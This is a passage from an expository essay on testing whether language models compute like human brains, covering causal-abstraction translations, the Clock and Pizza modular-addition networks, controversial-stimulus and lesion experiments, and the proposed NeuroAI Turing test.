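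Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result. If the translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, then every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it and meets three conditions. The network must have enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and each layer must be able to lead to every possible output.

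If the translation is unrestricted and each input leaves a unique trace in the network, the translation can recognise the input, work out the value that any variable would have, and find an activation that makes the rest of the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The translation is then carrying out the algorithm itself, using the network's trace only to identify the input. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this difficulty in philosophy, arguing that if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation.

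In practice the translation has to be learned from examples, which makes it less powerful. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues' most flexible translations got more than 80% of swaps right in an untrained network. But with an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, even these translations stayed at around 50%. Sutter and colleagues think the translations were too small to find the match.

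### Restricting the translation

The natural reply is to allow only simple translations. Geiger and colleagues build this restriction into their definition, so a system carries out an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of translations. They give an example of what goes wrong if the class is too broad. A circuit works out in a single step whether the two pairs are alike. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses that record. By combining the record with the final answer, an observer can calculate whether the second pair matches. Under that translation, the circuit counts as using the two-step algorithm, although it never compares the results for the two pairs.

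Most researchers allow only linear translations, for the same reason that they use linear encoding models. This restriction helped distinguish trained language models from untrained ones in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. But linear translations sometimes did better than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Linear translations can also miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in a list, but the researchers know of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Linear translations can find variables that aren't there, too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some translations link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the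 gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, but adding flexibility made such false pathways more likely.

Other recent work adds limits but still leaves some choice in how to match a network to an algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks using linear maps that can't amplify activations, and notes that a network can still align with an algorithm in more than one way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works out which changes of representation leave an abstraction valid, but it takes the algorithm as given.

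Testing on new cases seems to help more than a perfect rule for translations would. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible translation on sentences with one set of names, it mostly failed on sentences with other names. It had learned which activations produce particular names instead of finding a variable that the network uses. Researchers can also swap several variables, predict a different answer for each swap, and choose the directions without training them on those answers. The arithmetic experiments on Claude did all of this when they replaced 21 or 42 with 63. Far fewer algorithms could pass all of these tests than could pass just one.

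This narrows the possibilities only for the model. The evidence from the brain is still mostly recordings, which many more algorithms could fit. Even if researchers knew exactly how a model works and the model predicted the brain recordings perfectly, the brain might be running Clock while the model runs Pizza.

### How closely the steps have to match

Even complete knowledge of both systems wouldn't settle whether they compute alike, because people disagree about how much detail an algorithm includes. Described coarsely, even the Clock and Pizza networks share an algorithm, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons had a frequency of 15, so their response repeated about every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers. A neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and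 four below it. In both this network and the Clock network the paper examined, each group of neurons in this way narrows the answer to a spaced-out set of candidates, much as knowing a remainder does, and the groups together pick out one number.

There are good reasons to prefer a coarse standard like this. Programmers say that two computers run the same program even if their processors carry out its instructions differently. Guest and Martin mention processors that guess which instructions will come next and execute them early, so the hardware's steps don't exactly match the code's. Similarly, Geiger and colleagues treat stochastic gradient descent, the standard family of methods for training networks, as one algorithm despite its many versions. People's brains also differ in detail. If sharing an algorithm required a neuron-by-neuron match, no two people would add in the same way, and the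 question about language models would have an uninteresting answer.

A coarse description may also explain more than an exact one. Suppose a network follows the two-step algorithm except on one input, where it treats a differing pair as a match. A more complicated algorithm would describe the network perfectly, but the simpler one lets us say that the network made a mistake. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that simpler algorithms may generally lead to better predictions.

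But a claim can be so coarse that it explains nothing. Guest and Martin's example is that networks and brains both perform "a nonlinear transformation of an input". Fine differences can also matter in practice. We can ignore the difference between Clock and Pizza if we only want to know what the two adding networks will answer, but not if we want to know which sums will go wrong after damage, because only the Pizza network fails on numbers from opposite sides of the circle.

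The right level of detail for a claim that a network computes like a brain depends on what the claim is meant to predict, and researchers should choose that level before they look at the results. Dehaene and Naccache made such a choice when they treated the workspace's lack of dedicated neurons as an implementation detail. A reasonable minimum is enough detail to rule out at least one other algorithm that could do the same task. A reasonable maximum is the level at which two people doing the task still match, since a model shouldn't have to resemble a person more closely than another person does.

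## Experiments that would support or refute brain-like computation

Researchers who claim that a model computes like a brain can say in advance which results would count against them. The answer depends on which of the four claims they are making:

| Claim | Supporting result | Result against it | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The model predicts responses to new texts in new people | It fails although the recordings are reliable | Sentence length, position and word rate; an untrained network |
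| Shared representation | Both systems treat the same inputs as similar, even when rival models disagree about them | Each system reliably makes distinctions that the other doesn't | Static word vectors |
| Shared functional organisation | Damage to matching parts impairs the same abilities and spares the same others | Matching damage has different effects | Random damage of equal severity |
| Shared algorithm | Changing each intermediate quantity has the same effect in both systems | One system lacks a quantity, or doesn't use it in the same way | A rival algorithm that does the task equally well |

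More prediction scores on ordinary text are unlikely to help much with the last three claims. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* points out that very different models match neural data about equally well, especially when the mapping from model to brain is flexible. Experiments that change the input, the model or, where possible, the brain are more informative.

### Inputs on which rival models disagree

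*Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed testing models of vision on images that two models classify differently. People's responses can't agree with both models, so each image provides evidence against at least one. Similarly, 10 + 4 on an ordinary clock face distinguishes the Clock and Pizza algorithms, while 7 + 7 doesn't.

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) used this method on nine language models, from counts of word pairs to transformers. They showed 100 English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence they would be more likely to encounter. When the researchers paired sentences from Reddit at random, the models didn't differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices.

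The researchers then searched for pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite orders. GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a log probability of −32.26 and "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" −50.72, which makes the first sentence about 100 million times as likely under the model. ELECTRA, another transformer, scored the sentence about rust much higher, and all ten people who saw the pair chose it too. Across all such pairs, GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people's choices best, and six of the nine models did significantly worse than predictions based on other people's choices.

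To find larger disagreements between models, Golan and colleagues replaced words in natural sentences until one model assigned the result a much lower probability and another didn't. On pairs of these artificial sentences, only GPT-2 predicted people's choices about as well as other people's choices did. But it assigned a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", which all ten people chose. When people chose between a natural sentence and an altered version that a model rated at least as likely, they usually chose the natural one, and every model predicted their choices worse than chance.

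These models are old, and the participants made deliberate judgements outside a scanner. But an experimenter could use the same method with brain recordings by choosing sentences for which two encoding models predict different responses.

A related test of shared representation is whether the inputs that different brains represent similarly are also the ones that different models represent similarly. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) measured how consistently each image was represented across recordings from human visual cortex and across vision models. The two sets of scores were hardly correlated, even for brain areas involved in recognising objects. Noise in the brain data could explain part of this, but we would expect a stronger correlation if all good visual systems converged on one representation.

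### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

Researchers can also use an encoding model to choose stimuli. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences during fMRI. The team averaged the response of the left-hemisphere language network to each sentence and fitted a regression to predict this average from a middle layer of GPT2-XL. Its predictions for held-out sentences correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

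They then used the encoding model to rank about 1.8 million sentences and picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. The "drive" sentences included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and "People on Insta Be Like, 'Gross!'" The "suppress" sentences included "We were sitting on the couch." Three new people read both sets, mixed in with the original 1,000. On average, responses to the drive sentences were 85.7% higher than responses to the original sentences, and responses to the suppress sentences were 97.5% lower.

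The researchers showed four more people each kind of sentence in separate blocks. The drive sentences raised the response by only 12.9%, while the suppress sentences lowered it by 56.6%. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. For individual sentences, the correlation between predicted and actual responses in the first three people was 0.43. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that even a perfect model would reach only 0.62, because people differ and the recordings are noisy.

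This is much better evidence of correspondence than an ordinary brain score, because the researchers made the predictions before collecting the data, and the predictions held for new people and for sentences unlike those used to fit the model. But the language network's average response is one number per sentence, which many mechanisms could predict. The language network responded most to sentences that were surprising or not quite well formed. An encoding model based on BERT, a different kind of transformer, also predicted held-out responses well.

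A test of mechanism could compare how strongly the brain's language network responds to sentences selected using rival models. One set could come from GPT2-XL's encoding model, another from BERT's, and a third from a formula that uses only surprisal and grammaticality. If GPT2-XL's sentences didn't produce a stronger response than the formula's, the experiment would provide no evidence that GPT2-XL resembles the brain in any way beyond sensitivity to those two properties.

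### Removing one kind of information at a time

If a model predicts a brain area because both represent a certain property, removing that property from the model's activations should lower the prediction for that area more than for others. With invented correlations for two areas, a convincing result would look like this:

| Removed from the activations | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
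| Surprisal | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Word meaning | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Random directions, equal in number | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Removing surprisal lowers the score for area A by 100 × (0.20 − 0.12) / 0.20 = 40%, and for area B by only 5%. This alone could mean that predictions for area A are more fragile. Removing word meaning rules out that explanation because it lowers the score more for area B than for area A. Neuroscientists call this combination of results a double dissociation. Jia's L-PACT analysis found a double dissociation in only 1 of 300 pairwise tests.

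*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) applies this design to properties of meaning, using fMRI recordings of seven people listening to stories. The full and reduced models use the same training and test data, so a difference in the data split can't explain a drop in the score.

Researchers can also add a specialisation to a model instead of removing information. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares six versions of a model, each specialised in a different cognitive domain. At each voxel, it subtracts the six versions' average prediction score from each version's score, which cancels out anything that makes the voxel easy for all of them to predict. It then ranks the versions by how much better they predict activity inside a brain system than outside it. If specialisation made no difference,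 the version specialised in that system's domain would rank first about one time in six.

The result stated in the paper's title supports a link between the model's domains and the brain's. It doesn't show that the two share a functional organisation, though, because the brain's social areas respond to stories about people, and a model specialised in social reasoning may simply contain more information about people.

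### Training models away from the brain or towards it

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained models to predict brain activity badly and checked what else they lost. They used small BERT, GPT-2 and Llama models and fMRI recordings of people reading either a chapter of Harry Potter or transcripts of spoken stories. Each model had two goals, with the total loss

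*L* = 0.1 *L*<sub>language</sub> + 10 *L*<sub>brain</sub>

One part of the training kept the model good at predicting words. In the other part, an added output layer learned to predict the fMRI signal, while the training step changed the rest of the network to make that prediction harder. A control model went through the same training with the fMRI images in shuffled order, so the training did not push it to lose information about the brain's responses to the text.

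They compared only pairs of models that predicted words about equally well but differed in how well they predicted brain recordings. For BERT and the Harry Potter recordings, the models for six of the eight participants qualified. Across more than 200 sets of probing tasks, the models trained to predict the recordings poorly generally did worse than the controls, especially on syntax and meaning. The effect was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it just missed significance with one set of recordings (*p* = 0.055), and the results with the other set were inconsistent.

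Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs to align with the brain to keep its linguistic competence. Their result also fits the view that models and brains share only information. Brain activity depends on the grammar and meaning of the text, so a network can become worse at predicting it by discarding information about both. Probes for grammar and meaning will then do worse too. The shuffled recordings control for the unusual training method but don't rule out this explanation. A better control would discard an equal amount of linguistic information that doesn't help predict brain activity.

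Training in the other direction, called brain-tuning, can give a model information it lacked. Speech models had matched the brain's language areas mainly through low-level features such as speech sounds. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained three such models to reproduce the fMRI responses of people listening to 6.4 hours of stories. The tuned models were better at predicting new recordings from the language areas and relied less on low-level features. They also outperformed both the original models and models tuned on shuffled recordings at tasks that benefit from knowing what words mean.

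Tuning the speech models on the activations of text models also helped on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most. The brain recordings may therefore have supplied much the same information about meaning that a text model can. A brain-tuned model's higher brain score isn't evidence that networks and brains converge independently, because the researchers trained the model to match the brain.

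Toneva says that tuned models can also predict activity in new people listening to new stories, and suggests examining the models' internal workings to find new hypotheses about the auditory cortex. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a study in which pushing language models' activations along directions shared with fMRI data raised reasoning accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, in models with up to 72 billion parameters. If equally strong pushes along directions found without brain data didn't help as much, this would be evidence that the models use some of the distinctions they share with brains.

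### Comparing damage with damage

Comparing damaged models with brain-damaged patients is the most direct test of a shared functional organisation, but only if researchers choose which parts of the model to damage before they see the errors. In a hypothetical example, patients with damage to area A name 30% of pictures with a word of related meaning, such as "dog" for a cat, and 5% with a word of similar form, such as "cap". Patients with damage to area B make errors of meaning on 8% of pictures and errors of form on 27%. Both groups get 35% wrong, so severity doesn't explain the difference between them.

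The experimenter would first use a localiser to find the units in a model that correspond to each area, then damage each set until the model also gets 35% wrong. If the model and the brain share an organisation, one lesion should cause mostly errors of meaning and the other mostly errors of form. If both lesions produced the same mixture of errors as random damage, that would be evidence against a shared organisation. The search for aphasia-like lesions instead started from the errors and looked for damage that would produce them.

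*Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* instead compares the internal activity of four models with brain activity in people. For the comparison with people at rest, it uses the models' activity after they have answered a question, and assumes that the two states are comparable. Even a close resemblance between these patterns of activity wouldn't show that damage affects models and brains in the same way.

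The human data in the lesion test also has limits that researchers can't remove. Strokes don't follow the boundaries of functional areas, and a patient's brain has usually had time to adapt before anyone tests it. Letting the damaged model train for a while before testing it would make the comparison fairer.

### As close to brains as brains are to each other

None of these experiments determines how similar to a brain a model has to be before it counts as brain-like. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla, Nayebi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the differences between individual brains as the standard. A machine passes Turing's original test if people can't distinguish its behaviour from a human's. The new test also requires the model's internal activity to differ from a brain's by no more than individual brains normally differ from each other.

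The researcher picks a measure *M*, such as regression or RSA, corrects it for noise and calculates two sets of values:

- between brains: *M*(*X*<sub>*i*</sub>, *X*<sub>*j*</sub>) for every pair of individuals
- between the model and brains: *M*(*X*<sub>model</sub>, *X*<sub>*i*</sub>) for every individual

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model isn't systematically further from the brains than the brains are from one another.

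Suppose comparing four people in pairs gives six similarities of 0.49, 0.52, 0.53, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59, averaging 0.54. The model's similarities to the four people are 0.45, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.51, averaging 0.485. The model reaches about 90% of the similarity between people but still fails a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set tends to have lower values. Only 4 of the 210 possible arrangements would put the model's values this low or lower. Counting equally extreme results in the other direction gives *p* = 8/210, or about 0.04.

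Models are already close to this standard in some areas. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals in a common test of the macaque's visual cortex, and nearly 90% in the mouse's. Models are still far below the standard in part of the macaque's frontal cortex, and they haven't reached it for human hearing or language.

The test can be too easy to pass. With only three people, there are three similarities between people and three between the model and people, so the lowest possible *p* in a two-sided rank-sum test is 2/20 = 0.10. No model could then fail at the 0.05 level, and only the second condition could exclude a bad one. The values also aren't independent, since each person appears in several pairs. A better rule would require researchers to show that the gap is smaller than a limit set in advance.

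Feather and colleagues accept that a small or noisy dataset can make the test too easy, but they attribute this to the data. If a model passes, they recommend testing it on harder datasets and with other measures. A model can even be more similar to people than people are to each other, because it may resemble an average brain without any one person's peculiarities.

Others might object that the test is too strict, since no model may ever match a brain so closely. The reply is that models have nearly done so in several areas, and that the remaining gaps show researchers where to look. They might also worry that researchers will optimise their models to pass the test instead of to understand the brain. Feather and colleagues respond that the test isn't tied to one measure, and that years of benchmarking haven't simply pushed brain scores up.

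The more basic problem is that the test measures representations. Feather and colleagues place these at Marr's algorithmic level, but a network can pass the test with a different algorithm. In a population of Clock networks that each use a different frequency, all of them add correctly, and CKA between the number vectors of any two is about 0. A Pizza network with yet another frequency would also add correctly and would be no further from the Clock networks than they are from one another, so it would pass. A more suitable measure would avoid this mistake, but choosing one requires knowing which differences matter. The test is therefore best used as a standard for shared representation.

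### Workspace tests that remain open

Dehaene and Naccache proposed several tests of whether J-space works like the brain's global workspace. The experiments on blended countries and on holding two things in mind partly addressed the first two tests below, but didn't settle them. The opposing view in the table is that J-space is an ordinary working memory.

| Test | If J-space is like the brain's workspace | If it is an ordinary working memory |
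|---|---|---|
| Show an image at gradually increasing contrast | Its content enters J-space suddenly at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers rises smoothly | Its strength in J-space rises smoothly too |
| Give two demanding tasks at once | One result delays or excludes the other | Both results appear about as often as they do separately |
| Present sequences with a local and a global pattern | Removing J-space content impairs only the prediction of the global pattern | It impairs both or neither |

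In the contrast test, the results at the threshold matter most. Suppose the strength of a concept in J-space runs from 0 to 1, and a little random noise is added to the image so that the model's runs differ. The workspace theory predicts that the same faint image will give a value near 0 on some runs and near 1 on others, while the opposing view predicts values around 0.5 on every run. The averages could be identical, so researchers have to look at individual runs. They also need to measure the rest of the activation as a baseline, because it also switched sharply in the experiment with blended countries.

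The two-task test needs two calculations because holding a topic in mind caused little interference. If each result appears in J-space in 95% of trials when the model does one calculation, both should appear in about 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% of trials when it does two independently. If a narrow bottleneck limits the model, both results should appear together far less often, or the second should appear only in later layers, which would resemble the delay in people.

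The local-global test comes from research on patients with impaired consciousness. People hear the sequence AAAAB again and again. The final B breaks the local pattern of repeated As, and the brain responds to this even in sleep or coma. But the global pattern predicts the B, and Dehaene and Naccache say that people need to be conscious to learn the global pattern.

One could give a language model the sequence AAAAB nine times, followed by AAAA. In the nine sequences, A is followed by another A 27 times and by B nine times, so a system that uses only the previous letter should give A a probability of 75%, while one that has learned the whole sequence should give B a probability near 100%. If J-space works like the brain's workspace, removing its content should shift the prediction from B towards A. If the model still predicts B, attention may have copied the answer from the earlier sequences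 without using J-space. Removing random directions of equal size would show whether any damage has the same effect.

Dehaene and Naccache also want to know whether J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge. If it does, changing that representation should make the model check its answer more often or decline to give one. A word such as "unsure" in the readout wouldn't be enough evidence.

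### Testing whether models predict words as the brain does

The claim that a model predicts upcoming words as the brain does is a good example because researchers have tested it more than most. If it is a claim about a shared algorithm, it could mean that both systems use context to assign probabilities to possible next words, then compare those probabilities with the word that arrives. The intermediate quantities are the probabilities and the size of the mismatch.

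The podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues supports both parts, since brain activity matched GPT-2's predictions before a word began and was higher after an unexpected one. There are at least three rival explanations:

- The activity before a word reflects only the words already heard.
- The brain represents the general meaning of the situation without predicting particular words.
- Unexpected words produce more activity because they are harder to fit into the sentence, not because they violate a prediction.

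The first is a serious possibility, because *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* found that the meanings of individual words account for most of the match between models and fMRI responses.

Testing it requires pairs of sentences that use the same words but lead to different predictions. "The dog that the pirate watched buried the" should lead to "bone", and "The pirate that the dog watched buried the" should lead to "treasure". The last three words are identical, and the noun nearer to "buried" suggests the wrong answer. A model that ignores word order makes the same guess for both sentences, so it is right half the time. If activity before the final word matched the right prediction in 120 of 200 such sentences, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because 120 is 2.8 standard deviations above the expected 100.

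That result would leave the second explanation open, since the idea of a dog burying something already resembles "bone". The experimenter could compare contexts that describe much the same situation but make "bone" more or less likely. If the brain computes probabilities, the signal for "bone" before the word appears should be stronger when the word is more likely. The response after the word should also depend on the strength of that earlier signal, which the third explanation doesn't predict.

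The experimenter can then replace the model's representation of "bone" with that of "treasure" just before the output. The model's prediction should change, and its altered activations should predict brain activity before the next word less accurately than the original activations did. They should still predict the response to earlier words equally well. This result would connect a quantity the model uses to a particular part of the brain's response.

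Nobody can perform the matching intervention on a person, which would replace the concept "bone" with "treasure" in the brain and leave everything else alone. Dehaene and Naccache call the concept swaps in Claude "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists". Researchers also can't record every relevant neuron in a person, return a brain to exactly the same state for a second trial, or damage a chosen area and then restore it.

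A cruder intervention is possible in patients who already have electrodes in the relevant brain area. Briefly stimulating that area just before a predictable word might remove the word's processing advantage without preventing the patient from understanding it. This would show that the area contributes to prediction, but not that it computes probabilities like a language model's.

Current evidence suggests that the brain anticipates words and that its expectations often resemble a language model's. The claim that models predict words as the brain does is much stronger, and there is some evidence against it. GPT-2 assigns high probability to some sentences that people reject. Larger models predict text better, but their estimates of how surprising words are fit reading times worse. The models' probabilities therefore differ from the brain's in at least some cases. No one has tested whether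 the two systems compute these probabilities by similar steps, because the test would require changing those steps in a person.
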